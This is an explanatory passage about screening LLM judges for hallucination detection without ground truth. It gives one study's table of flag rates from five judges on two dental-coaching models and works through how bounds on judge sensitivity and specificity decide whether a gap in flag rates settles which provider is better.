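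Judge models can produce the same ranking but very different hallucination rates. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five judges to look for hallucinations in 200 responses from each of two small models that coach dental hygiene students.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0% | 11.5% |
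| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% |

The highest hallucination rate any judge gave Qwen3-8B was almost nine times the lowest, but all five judges flagged it more often than Granite-4.1-8B. Their agreement is weaker evidence for this ranking than it seems, because they all read the same responses and an unlucky sample would have misled them all. Only GPT-6.1 Sol found a gap between the two models too large to attribute to chance. No expert labelled the responses, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Sol found hallucinations that the other judges missed or raised more false alarms. DeShong and colleagues therefore treat Granite's lower rate as a tendency, not an established difference.

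A ranking is more trustworthy when the gap is larger than any plausible difference in the judge's errors could produce. Suppose the judge flags 6% of one provider's responses and 14% of another's, with little sampling error. Suppose also that, based on separate labels, the judge's sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.8 for both providers and its specificity differs between them by at most four points. Differences within those limits could not produce the whole eight-point gap. Labelling about 200 responses without hallucinations from each provider would measure the specificity difference to within roughly four points.

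If the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.6, a flag rate of 6% means that the first provider's true hallucination rate is at most 10%. If both providers had the same true rate, unequal judge errors could explain a gap of at most 5.6 points. The observed gap is larger, so the first provider must hallucinate less, even though its true rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the gap were only three points, the same labels would not be enough to tell which provider was better.
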